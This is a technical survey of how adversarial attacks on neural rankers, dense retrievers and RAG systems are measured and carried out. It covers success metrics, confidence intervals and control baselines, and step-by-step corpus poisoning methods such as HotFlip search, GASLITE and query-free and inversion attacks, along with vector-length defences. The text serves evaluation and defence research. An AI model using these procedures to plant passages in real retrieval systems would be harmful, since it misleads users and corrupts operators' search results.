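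Boost depends heavily on where the targets start, since a passage at rank 1,000 can gain at most 999 places and one at rank 55 at most 54. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the success rate separately for each block of ten starting ranks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) instead divides the gain by the starting rank, and sets the value to zero if the passage stays outside the candidate set. By that formula, a move from rank 78 to rank 9 scores 88%, while a move from 5,000 to 900, which no searcher would notice, scores 82% if the candidate set holds at least 900 passages.

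The share of targets that rise can be computed in two ways. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, average the outcomes within each query and then across queries, whereas Parry and colleagues pool all the query-target pairs. The two methods give the same result when every query has the same number of targets. If one query has a single target that rises and another has nine that don't, the share is 50% by the first method and 10% by the second.

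An attacker who wants readers needs a high top-10 rate. One who has to get a passage past the retriever needs a high top-$k$ rate, with $k$ set to the size of the candidate set. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* calls this the success recall rate. The share of passages that rise in rank matches hardly any real attacker's goal. It shows that the model's score responds to the edit, which is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor measure of visibility.

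Two other measures suit narrower aims. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) counts a document as a success if it rises in the ranking for at least a fixed share of the queries in a group, which fits a site owner who cares about a whole subject. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how many helpful documents each adversarial document outranks, which fits an attacker who spreads harmful advice.

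### Loss of retrieval quality

Some attackers only want to make search results worse, and the system's operator cares about that damage whatever the attacker's goal. To measure it, the tester scores the clean and attacked rankings with an ordinary measure of ranking quality and reports the difference. Three such measures are common on MS MARCO.

Mean reciprocal rank, the leaderboard's measure, has this formula:

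$$\text{MRR@10}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{RR}(q),\qquad \text{RR}(q)=\begin{cases}1/\text{rank}_q & \text{if }\text{rank}_q\le 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the first labelled passage. The measure suits the development queries, which mostly have one label each.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), the main measure for the judged TREC queries, gives each passage in the top ten a gain $g_i$, usually its grade, and divides it by a factor that grows with the rank:

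$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible order}}$$

Some software uses $2^{\text{grade}}-1$ as the gain, which makes a perfect passage worth seven related ones instead of three. Either gain is acceptable if the clean and attacked runs use the same one.

Recall at $k$ is the fraction of known relevant passages that appear in the top $k$. It is the natural choice for a retriever that feeds a reranker, because the reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

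Suppose a query's labelled passage is at rank 1, and an injected passage takes that place and pushes it to rank 2. For this query:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance at 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| nDCG@10, one label | 1 | 0.63 |
| Recall at 10 | 1 | 1 |

The attack has succeeded completely if the attacker wanted the injected passage to be seen, but it has mostly failed if the goal was to hide the answer, which is still the second result. Pushing the answer off the page would take ten injected passages.

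The loss also depends on the labelled passage's original rank. If that rank is $r$, from 1 to 9, one passage injected above it lowers the reciprocal rank by $1/(r(r+1))$, which is a half at rank 1, a sixth at rank 2 and about 0.01 at rank 9. If the labelled passage was already outside the top ten, the measured loss is zero even if spam fills the page. A weak retriever can therefore look robust because its MRR was already low before the attack. Sparse labels hide more of the damage, since good passages without a label can drop in rank without changing the score.

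Parry and colleagues measure success separately for the content provider and the search provider. For the content provider, they manipulate one passage at a time in an otherwise ordinary list and report the share of manipulated passages that rise and the mean rank change. For the search provider, they report nDCG@10 and precision at 10 (the share of the top ten that is relevant) in two hypothetical extremes. In the worst case every non-relevant passage carries the attack, and in the best case only relevant passages do. The worst case bounds the harm if all spammers adopted the attack, not what a single spammer could achieve.

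### A changed answer

For an attack on a RAG system, let $t_q$ be the attacker's chosen answer to question $q$. The success rate is then:

$$\text{Answer ASR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer to } q \text{ gives } t_q]$$

It is difficult to define when a response "gives" the target answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026) counts a success if the target answer, or one of a prepared list of paraphrases, occurs anywhere in the response. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) also looks for the target as a string, after minor normalization. String matching takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it also counts a success when the response mentions the false claim in order to reject it.

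String matching and a language-model judge can give very different success rates. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) applied both to the same 100 answers from an undefended system. The target string appeared in 60 answers, while the judge labelled 35 as endorsing the target and 9 as uncertain. Dahal and Xiong also read 20 answers in which a defence had apparently caused a new success. Only 6 endorsed the false claim, and the other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the evidence. Judge models also make mistakes, so a person should check a sample of their labels.

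A language model may also give the target answer without any attack. Dahal and Xiong call an answer *newly induced* if it matches the target after poisoning but the answer to the same question with clean retrieval did not. If 10 of 100 answers match before the attack and 60 match after it, between 50 and 60 are newly induced. Finding the exact number requires comparing the two answers to each question.

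The denominator of a success rate needs the same care. *InceptionRAG* computes its "bypass rate" against a defence only on questions where the attack succeeded without the defence. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 questions, and 40 of those still succeed with the defence on. The bypass rate is 80%, but the success rate over all 100 questions is probably closer to 40%. It could be somewhat higher, because a defence sometimes makes a failed attack succeed, and the 50 failures were not rerun with the defence on.

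*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that the usual definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that declines most questions has a success rate near zero. None of the papers it reviews reports the share of refusals. Reporting accuracy beside the success rate, as the sparse-attention paper does, reveals this problem indirectly. It is better to report four shares that add up to 100%: the target answer, a correct answer, a refusal, and any other wrong answer. If the attacker only wants to make the system less useful, refusals also count as successes.

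### What the attack cost

A success rate should be reported with the size of the attack. For corpus poisoning, the usual measure of size is the poisoning rate, $|A|/|C|$. Fifty passages are about 0.0006% of MS MARCO's 8,841,823. The number of passages should be reported along with the percentage, because the same fifty passages are 0.09% of the 57,000-passage financial collection that Zhong and colleagues also attacked.

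Tiny poisoning rates sound more alarming than they should, because an injected passage competes only with the few passages that score well for the query, not with all 8.8 million others. The number of queries that each passage has to work for is often more informative. Fifty passages written for fifty known queries reach only those 50 queries, at a success rate of 100%, whereas fifty written for queries in general reach 2,443 of the 6,980 development queries, a rate of only 35%.

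The budget for a rank promotion attack is the size of the edit. In experiments by Karmakar and colleagues on a BERT reranker, PRADA changed about 12% of a passage's tokens, while the strongest one-word attack changed about 1.5%. Fluency and similarity are separate measures of whether a reader would notice the change.

Attacks also differ in how much computation they need, and papers report this in units that do not match. Zhong and colleagues use a separate GPU run of 5,000 token-replacement steps for each passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif run 100 iterations, but each one averages gradients over 50 variants of the text and then tries up to 128 substitute tokens at each of 20 positions, for a total of 5,000 gradient computations and roughly 256,000 trial substitutions per passage. GPU hours on a named card would be easier to compare.

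The number of calls to the victim model matters most for a black-box attacker, who may face rate limits or attract attention. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) reports the average number of queries sent to the victim. When a paper omits this figure, readers have to work it out from the algorithm. Bigdeli and colleagues' inference procedure uses a ranking model, apparently the victim itself in the main experiment, to score every candidate sentence at every insertion point and keeps the best, although they write that their trained attack model needs no further access to the victim. With ten candidate sentences and five insertion points, this would take 50 calls per target.

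### Sampling error

The test queries are a sample of those that users might send, so a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent trials is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard 95% interval:

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A 40% success rate on 100 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of ±9.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 31% or 49%. For a 35% rate on 6,980 queries, the interval is only ±1.1 points.

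The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers unreliable below a few hundred data points. It breaks down completely at the extremes. If an attack fails on all 43 judged queries of TREC 2019, the formula gives an interval of zero width around 0%. The Wilson interval, which Dahal and Xiong use for their individual rates, copes better:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

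When attacks succeed on none of 43 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to about 8%, so the defence might still fail against about 8% of attacks on other queries.

Both formulas assume independent trials, but five targets from one query are not independent. They compete with the same candidates, and the attack often uses the same query words for all five. If a query is easy to attack, several of its targets will probably rise together. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) treats clustering as a matter of how the researcher collected the data. Here the tester samples queries and then takes targets from each one, so the query is the sampled unit.

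With $m$ targets per query and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For a 40% rate on 100 pairs from 20 queries, the margin grows from 9.6 points to 16.6 at $\rho=0.5$. If the five outcomes for each query always agree, the 100 pairs are only as informative as 20, and the margin is 21.5 points. Increases this large occur in real data. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one. A simple remedy is to average the five outcomes for each query and compute the interval from those averages, with $n$ equal to the number of queries. With only 20 or 40 queries, even this interval is approximate.

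Corpus poisoning also makes the outcomes for different queries depend on each other, because the same injected passages produce all of them. An interval of one point over 6,980 queries describes how well that set of passages would do on more queries. Running the attack again from a different random start could produce a better or worse set, so the tester should repeat the attack several times and report the spread of the results.

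When two attacks run on the same queries, the tester should compute the difference for each query and then a confidence interval for the average difference. Suppose each attack succeeds on 40% of 200 queries, with one target per query and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes. Treating the two success rates as independent gives a margin of error of 9.6 points on the difference, and pairing the results by query reduces it to 6.8. Bigdeli and colleagues report that their best attack moved 44.5% of the mid-ranked development targets into the top ten, compared with 43.5% for the strongest earlier attack. They do not mark that gap as statistically significant, so a reader shouldn't conclude from it that their attack is better.

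### Two controls

A success rate means little without knowing what would have happened with no attack, or with a very lazy one.

The control is a passage without the attack's changes. In corpus poisoning, the tester injects the attacker's message without any optimized text. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this with toxic statements, each aimed at one of about fifty queries, and the statement alone never entered the top ten on any of nine retrievers. Their successes therefore came from the added text. In a rank promotion test, the tester stores and scores the original passage in the same way as the edited one. Its rank should not change, and if it does, the cause is a bug or randomness in the model.

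Adding harmless text of the same length as a control also helps. Parry and colleagues tested whether words from a reranker's own prompt raise a passage's rank, and compared them with unrelated phrases of equal token length. Some of the unrelated phrases also raised passages, by up to 111 ranks on the smallest model. Without that comparison, they might have attributed the whole effect to the prompt words.

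The lazy attack copies the query into the passage. It needs no gradients, surrogate model or skill, so a sophisticated attack is interesting only if it beats this baseline. On the nine retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, adding the query to a toxic statement put the statement in the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries when the attack targeted a single known query. They also reran an optimized attack by Zhong and colleagues, which did worse than query copying on three of the nine retrievers. Much of the shortfall arose because the optimized tokens changed when the researchers converted them to text and back. Against queries in general, whose wording the attacker does not know in advance, adding copied queries did not get the statement into even the top 100. The strength of this baseline depends on which queries the attacker targets, so the tester has to rerun it for each target.

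Karmakar and colleagues test something close to a copied query on rerankers. They put the word nearest to the query's average meaning at the start of the passage, which requires no access to the model. On the 2019 TREC queries, this raised the rank of 57% of the target passages on a BERT reranker, compared with 91% for their best gradient-guided placement. Bigdeli and colleagues compare their method with six earlier attacks but not with a copied query, which their own rules would forbid, so readers cannot tell how much ranking gain is lost by keeping the attack subtle.

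The simple attack should get as many tries as the sophisticated one. If a random on-topic sentence raises a target passage's rank 30% of the time, an attacker who tries ten independent sentences and keeps the best will raise the rank in 97% of cases. Most of that success comes from using the victim model's rankings to select the best sentence.

### A checklist for reading a reported success rate

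1. Find the definition of success, which is usually in the section on metrics and not in the abstract. If it is any rise in rank, look for the top-10 rate before drawing conclusions about visibility.
2. Check $k$. For a RAG system, compare it with the number of passages that the language model reads.
3. Identify the denominator. It may be all queries, all pairs of query and target, or only the cases that survived an earlier filter.
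4. Note where the targets started, and distrust a large boost without a median or a top-$k$ rate.
5. Ask whether the attacker had seen the test queries. Seeing them is legitimate for an attack on one known query but not for a claim about queries in general.
6. For a RAG system, find out whether string matching or a judge decided the outcome, and how many answers were refusals.
7. Write down the number of injected passages or changed words, the size of the collection, and the number of queries that each passage had to serve.
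8. Count the calls to the victim, including any that the attacker used to choose among finished variants.
9. Compute the interval from the number of queries, not the number of pairs, and check whether the attack ran more than once.
10. Subtract what the unmodified passage achieved, then compare the remainder with a copied query that had the same number of tries. If the paper has neither control, treat the rate as an upper limit on what the method itself contributed.

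## Testing a retriever against injected passages

To test a dense retriever against corpus poisoning, the tester adds passages to the index and counts the queries that return them. Writing the passages is the hard part. Most later work builds on or competes with the method of Zhong and colleagues, who assume a white-box attacker with a large sample of real queries.

### The gradient search

The attacker first decides how many passages to inject and splits the training queries into that many groups with k-means. This algorithm looks for clusters in which the query vectors lie close to their common mean. With fifty passages, MS MARCO's 502,939 training queries give about 10,000 queries per cluster. Each cluster $Q$ gets one passage, the string of tokens with the highest average similarity to its queries:

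$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)^\top E_P(a')$$

There are far too many possible strings to try them all, so the search improves one token at a time:

1. Take a random passage from the collection as the starting text, at a length of 50 tokens.
2. Draw a batch of 64 queries from the cluster and pick one position in the passage at random.
3. Use the gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much it would raise the average similarity at that position. Keep the best 100.
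4. Put each of the 100 into the passage in turn, run the encoder and compute the actual similarity.
5. Keep the best version if it beats the current passage, then return to step 2. Stop after 5,000 steps.

Step 3 is HotFlip, a technique that Ebrahimi and co-authors published in 2018 for attacking text classifiers. An encoder begins by looking up a vector $e_t$ for each token $t$. If $t'$ replaces $t$ and turns $a$ into $a'$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

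$$\text{sim}(q,a')\approx\text{sim}(q,a)+(e_{t'}-e_t)^\top\nabla_{e_t}\text{sim}(q,a)$$

Only one term depends on the new token, so the attacker can rank all the candidates by that term alone:

$$\arg\max_{t'\in V}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}e_{t'}^\top\nabla_{e_t}\text{sim}(q,a)$$

Multiplying the vocabulary's vectors by the gradient once estimates scores for all 30,000 or so tokens, whereas testing each one exactly would take 30,000 runs of the encoder per step. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is often a large change, so step 4 checks the candidates.

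### One swap in two dimensions

Suppose a cluster has two queries with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their mean is (0.8, 0.4). The passage has two tokens, both with the vector (0, 1). A toy encoder averages the token vectors and scales the result to length one, which gives (0, 1). The average similarity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

The gradient with respect to the second token is (0.4, 0), so the estimate favors tokens with a large first coordinate. Here are three candidates:

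| New token | Estimated similarity | Actual similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| (2, −2) | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The estimate ranks (2, −2) first and predicts an average similarity of 1.2, but a vector of length one can't average more than 0.89 here. The exact check selects (1, 0) instead, which changes the passage vector to (0.71, 0.71). The passage's similarity rises from 0 to 0.71 for one query and from 0.8 to 0.99 for the other. A real attack repeats this kind of choice thousands of times, with 768-dimensional vectors and an encoder whose response to a swap is much harder to predict.

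### What the 2023 experiments found

Zhong and colleagues attacked retrievers published between 2020 and 2022 and counted a success when an adversarial passage reached the top 20 results for a query. With fifty passages on MS MARCO, they report success rates of 98.6% for Contriever, 34.9% for Contriever-MS (the version with further training on MS MARCO) and 11.6% for ANCE, which was also trained on MS MARCO. The number of passages mattered a great deal for the models that were harder to attack. Against ANCE, the success rate was 0% with one passage and 2.3% with ten. On Natural Questions, five hundred passages were enough to succeed on at least half of the test queries for all five retrievers.

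Some of these figures may come from only the 43 judged queries of TREC 2019, as those in the later reproduction by Li and colleagues very probably do. For Contriever-MS, ANCE and a version of DPR trained on several datasets, all six rates with ten or fifty passages are multiples of 1/43 after rounding. The rates for the original Contriever do not fit this pattern, so the table may mix results from these queries with results from the full development set. If so, the 34.9% is 15 of the 43 queries (95% interval 22% to 50%), and ANCE's 11.6% is 5 of the 43 (95% interval 5% to 25%).

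The passages also worked on collections they were not written for. Zhong and colleagues added fifty passages, crafted using MS MARCO queries to attack Contriever, to eight other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for every query in HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia articles) and TREC-COVID (medical literature). They reached it least often in ArguAna, a set of debate arguments (69.8% of queries), and SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers (71.4%).

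One possible explanation is that the collections share similar queries. To test this, the researchers matched each test query to its nearest cluster of training queries and injected only that cluster's passage. For passages crafted on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 94.2% on new queries from the same dataset, but from 76.1% to 28.6% on SCIDOCS. So on a distant collection, most of the successes came from passages aimed at other groups of queries. These passages seem to score well against almost any query, which the geometry of Contriever's vectors helps explain.

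The passages hardly transferred between models, and the attack failed when it was optimized directly against BM25. BM25 also did not retrieve the passages made for Contriever.

ColBERT was harder to poison than Contriever, but fifty passages of 50 tokens still reached 11.5% of Natural Questions queries, and lengthening them to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. ColBERT keeps one vector per token, so a longer passage has more vectors that can match a query. For Contriever-MS, a single-vector model, length made little difference beyond 20 tokens. The success rate was 63.5% with 10 tokens, 81.6% with 20 and 79.2% with 100. The starting text also mattered little. Replacing a real passage with 50 blank placeholder tokens as the starting point lowered the success rate of ten passages against Contriever from 98.1% to 95.8%.

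### The reproduction and a cheaper search

In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues ran the original code and wrote a faster version. The original needed about four GPU hours per passage on an NVIDIA L40 card, or 200 hours for a set of fifty. The faster version needed 15 minutes per passage because it computes the mean vector of each batch of queries in advance and optimizes the passage against that one vector, instead of handling every pair of query and passage separately.

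This is exact for an inner product, though the paper presents it as an approximation. The average of the similarities equals the similarity to the average, and the same holds for the gradients, so both versions should choose the same tokens when given the same batch. The paper says the faster version varies more between runs partly because it uses a single gradient, but this cannot be the reason if the batches are the same. Random starting texts, which the paper also mentions, are a more likely cause.

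The table compares top-20 success rates for fifty passages on MS MARCO. Each rerun figure comes from a single run, while the faster version's figures are averages over five runs.

| Retriever | Original report | Rerun of the original code | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 34.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 13.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
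| DPR, trained on several datasets | 16.3% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| ANCE | 11.6% | 11.6% | 19.5% |

With only 43 queries, most of the differences could be due to chance. The exception is Contriever-MS, where the gap between 15 successes (34.9%) and 41 is too large for that. There is a similar gap on Natural Questions, where a single passage scored 0.5% in the original report and 48.4% in the rerun. Li and colleagues suspected a typing error and wrote to the original researchers, but had received no answer when they published. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 34.9% figure is weak evidence that training on MS MARCO protects a retriever.

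The number of steps also affects comparisons. Li and colleagues tested searches of 1,000 to 20,000 steps and found that longer ones generally did better, especially with only one passage. They also mention approximate greedy gradient descent, a variant published by Su and co-authors in 2024 that selects candidate tokens by a different rule and runs 3,000 steps by default. A fair comparison with the 5,000-step original would give both methods the same computing time.

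### GASLITE and three levels of query knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif needed a stronger attack to measure how badly a retriever can fail. Their method, GASLITE, also aims at the mean query vector and relies on HotFlip's estimate, but it differs in three ways. It averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the text, which makes the estimate more reliable for large changes. It replaces tokens at several positions before computing a new gradient. It also discards any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and tokenized again.

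In a test with one passage, one topic and one retriever, the full attack reached 84.6% of known queries. With a single feature removed, the share fell to 80.7% when the attack was limited to one position at a time, 74.4% without a check on the text, and 71.2% without gradient averaging.

Each adversarial passage opens with a message the attacker wants people to read, followed by 100 optimized tokens. The attacker can read the model's weights but not the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif vary what the attacker knows about the queries:

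- The attacker knows the exact query and writes one passage for it. GASLITE put its passage first for every query tested on all nine retrievers.
- The attacker knows the topic. The tests covered eight topics, including Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines, with between 116 and 494 MS MARCO queries each. Half of a topic's queries guided the attack and the other half measured it.
- The attacker wants to reach queries of every kind and has a random sample of 25,000 training queries. The test used the whole development set.

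The table gives the share of held-out queries with an adversarial passage in the top ten. The topic figures are averages over the eight topics.

| Retriever | Score | Topic, 1 passage | Topic, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | inner product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | inner product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
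| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | inner product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | inner product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Against every retriever, ten passages aimed at one topic did better than a hundred aimed at general queries. The contrast is sharpest for aMPNet, which looks nearly immune in the last column but returned the attacker's message for about a quarter of the queries on a chosen topic. Testing only general queries would miss topic-specific attacks, which are the more realistic threat.

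Some of the held-out queries closely resemble those the attacker used. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of held-out queries least similar to the attacker's, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries. Similar wording therefore explains part of the attack's success but not most of it.

In a more commercial test, they invented a phone brand, added 200 passages promoting rival phones to MS MARCO, and injected ten passages promoting the invented brand. With E5 as the retriever, ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten for held-out queries about buying a phone. Adding optimized text put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of those queries, about as often as the iPhone.

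Another experiment tested whether the passages still work after an application processes them. The researchers inserted ten finished passages on Harry Potter at random points in the text of the first novel, then loaded all seven novels into OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches the user's documents. The program split the text into its own chunks, which often mixed adversarial and ordinary sentences. The attacker's message still reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% for the message without optimized text. The 95% interval is wide because there were so few questions, but its lower end of 43% is still well above 5%, and its upper end is 82%.

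### Why the older attack scores below 6% in GASLITE's tests

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the method of Zhong and colleagues on general MS MARCO queries. Even with 100 injected passages, it placed a passage in the top ten for fewer than 6% of the queries on every retriever. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 paper, however, reports a 98.6% success rate for Contriever with 50 passages.

The choice of models explains some of the difference between the papers' overall findings, since GASLITE's tests include several retrievers that the original never faced, but it cannot explain the result for Contriever, which both papers attacked. The stricter cutoff also lowers the rate, because passages at ranks 11 to 20 no longer count. The attacker in the newer test had 25,000 queries instead of about half a million, but this probably matters less, since 100 clusters still have 250 queries each on average, enough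 to estimate a mean direction fairly well.

The newer test also requires every passage to begin with the attacker's message, a difference that probably matters more. In the 2023 paper's experiment, a fixed opening sharply reduced success rates.

The other difference is that an attacker posts text, while the original method optimizes tokens. A tokenizer may split a rare word into pieces, and the search can combine pieces in ways that normal text never would. If it places the piece "foot" before the piece "ball", the printed result is "football", which the tokenizer then encodes as one token with a different vector. This caused much of the older attack's shortfall on single known queries. In the topic tests, GASLITE still did better when Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the older attack on its raw tokens, so the older attack's search is also weaker.

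No published experiment separates these causes for general queries. A tester could start from the 2023 design and change the cutoff, the number of training queries, the fixed opening and the conversion to text one at a time. Whatever the design, the final measurement should use passages that have gone through the system as plain text.

### Attacks without any queries

All of these attacks need a sample of queries, and companies rarely publish their search logs. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues therefore used passages instead of queries. The attacker clusters the passages in the collection and writes text that resembles the average passage of each cluster. Injecting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one for ArguAna and six for the financial collection FiQA, was enough to place an injected passage in the top 20 for over 80% of queries on both collections with either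 version of Contriever. Both versions of DPR and a newer retriever, Dragon+, were barely affected.

Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also do without queries, and they give up token swapping altogether. They take an existing passage and look for nonsense that the retriever encodes almost identically, so that the nonsense appears wherever the original would. The attack needs two networks. A reconstruction model learns to recover a passage's tokens from the vectors that the retriever computes for them. Then a small perturbation model $\varphi$, trained afresh for each target, alters those vectors. It minimizes

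$$L=\lVert\varphi(e_d)-e_d\rVert^2-\min(L_{CE},\,5)$$

where $e_d$ holds the token vectors of the original passage and the squared distance is averaged over their entries. $L_{CE}$ is large when the reconstruction model no longer recovers the original words. The first term keeps the vectors close to the original, and the second rewards different words until the difference is large enough. The reconstruction model then turns the altered vectors into text.

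This formula does not check the finished text. The retriever encodes the new words from scratch, and the resulting vector may differ from the one the perturbation model produced. A tester should therefore measure the similarity again after decoding.

Li and Lupart report that their attack takes under two minutes per passage, four times faster than the quickest HotFlip version, with about equal success in white-box tests. They also find that their passages transfer better to other models and score as more natural under a language model. The reported time does not include training a reconstruction model, which the attacker must do for each retriever. Their success rate is the share of rankings in which an adversarial passage changes the position of any relevant passage, so it is not directly comparable to an appearance rate. The 2019 TREC queries have 95 relevant passages each by their count,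 so an adversarial passage could count as a success while ranking well below the first page of results.

Both attacks require knowledge of the collection, which GASLITE's attacker cannot read, instead of knowledge of the queries. This requirement is easy to meet for a public wiki but may be impossible to meet for a company's internal documents.

Embedding inversion, a closely related technique, uses a model that takes a vector and writes a text that the encoder would map close to it. Vec2Text is one such method, and the reconstruction model of Li and Lupart draws on it. A poisoner could compute the mean of a query cluster and use an inversion model to generate matching text without searching over tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their own objective amounts to inversion with constraints and suggest that better inversion models could reduce the computation that attacks require. One likely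 obstacle is that inversion models learn from real texts, and the mean of thousands of query vectors need not resemble the vector of any real text.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Many newer retrievers use a large language model as the encoder in place of BERT. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tests six of these retrievers and two older-style encoders, Contriever and BGE-M3, against an optimized version of HotFlip. The attacker has full access to the weights and injects 50 passages of 50 tokens each. The table shows top-20 success rates, averaged over five runs.

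| Retriever | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 89.3% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.1% | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| ReasonEmbed | 10.1% | 11.9% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 8.4% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 0.7% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper concludes that retrievers based on language models resist poisoning better than older encoders, but the comparison with Contriever makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Compared with BGE-M3, the results on MS MARCO are mixed, because ReasonEmbed and DIVER were less resistant than BGE-M3. Training for queries that need reasoning does not predict resistance either. ReasonEmbed, DIVER and ReasonIR were all trained this way, yet ReasonIR was among the hardest to attack. Larger models may be more resistant. Within the Qwen3 family,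 the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion, although on Natural Questions the middle-sized model was slightly more resistant than the largest.

A retriever with low rates against this attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 retriever, on Stella (1.5 billion parameters) and on GTE-ModernBERT, a smaller encoder with a newer design. When the attack targeted a single known query, it always placed a passage in the top ten. When it targeted a known topic, the Qwen3 model and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine older retrievers, and Stella was slightly more robust. These findings do not contradict the Qwen3 results in the table, which come from a much larger model, a weaker attack and a wider range of queries. aMPNet,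 for example, had a rate below 1% on general queries but a substantial rate on a single topic.

GTE's row of zeros could mean that no short text comes close to many queries, or that this search fails to find one. Li and colleagues (2026) could not identify the cause, partly because GTE's developers have not documented its training. Running GASLITE on the same model with a single known query would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it succeeds there, the search works on GTE, and the zeros are evidence about attacks that target many queries at once.

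The 2026 study also injected the passages crafted against each model into the collections searched by the others. Success stayed below 1% for every pairing on all three datasets, even with Contriever as the victim. An attacker who picks the wrong public model therefore gains almost nothing. The experiment left out attackers who first train a surrogate on the victim's rankings, because a poor surrogate would make the victim look safer than it is. The low success rate doesn't protect a company that uses an unmodified public retriever, since an attacker can download the same weights.

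### Why some retrievers are easier to poison

An inner product depends on direction and length:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\lVert E_Q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_P(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

A passage with a very long vector can outscore better matches even if the vector points only roughly toward the query. In the two-dimensional example, if the encoder did not scale its output to length one, a token with the vector (10, 0) would give a similarity of 4.2, compared with 0.6 for the previous winner, (1, 0). With scaling, the long token scores slightly less than (1, 0).

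Contriever allows a passage to raise its score by having a longer embedding. In tests without queries on ArguAna, Li and colleagues found that embeddings had an average length of 8.51 for adversarial passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. An adversarial passage could therefore match an ordinary one's score with a fifth of its cosine. For Dragon+, which was hard to attack, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of 8%. The longer embeddings also explain why the attack succeeded on distant collections, where passages aimed at unrelated queries still filled the results.

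Zhong and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by capping the length of all passage vectors in Contriever and changing nothing else. On Natural Questions, a cap of 1.75 cut the attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. (The paper's formula inverts the fraction, which would lengthen long vectors. The intended factor is $\min(\lVert E\rVert,\alpha)/\lVert E\rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the cap.) Ben-Tov and Sharif changed the attack instead, penalizing long vectors during the search so that passages would pass a length filter on Contriever-MS. Ten passages on a known topic then reached 9.6% of queries instead of nearly all. A better search might reach more queries under that limit, but length accounts for most of Contriever's weakness.

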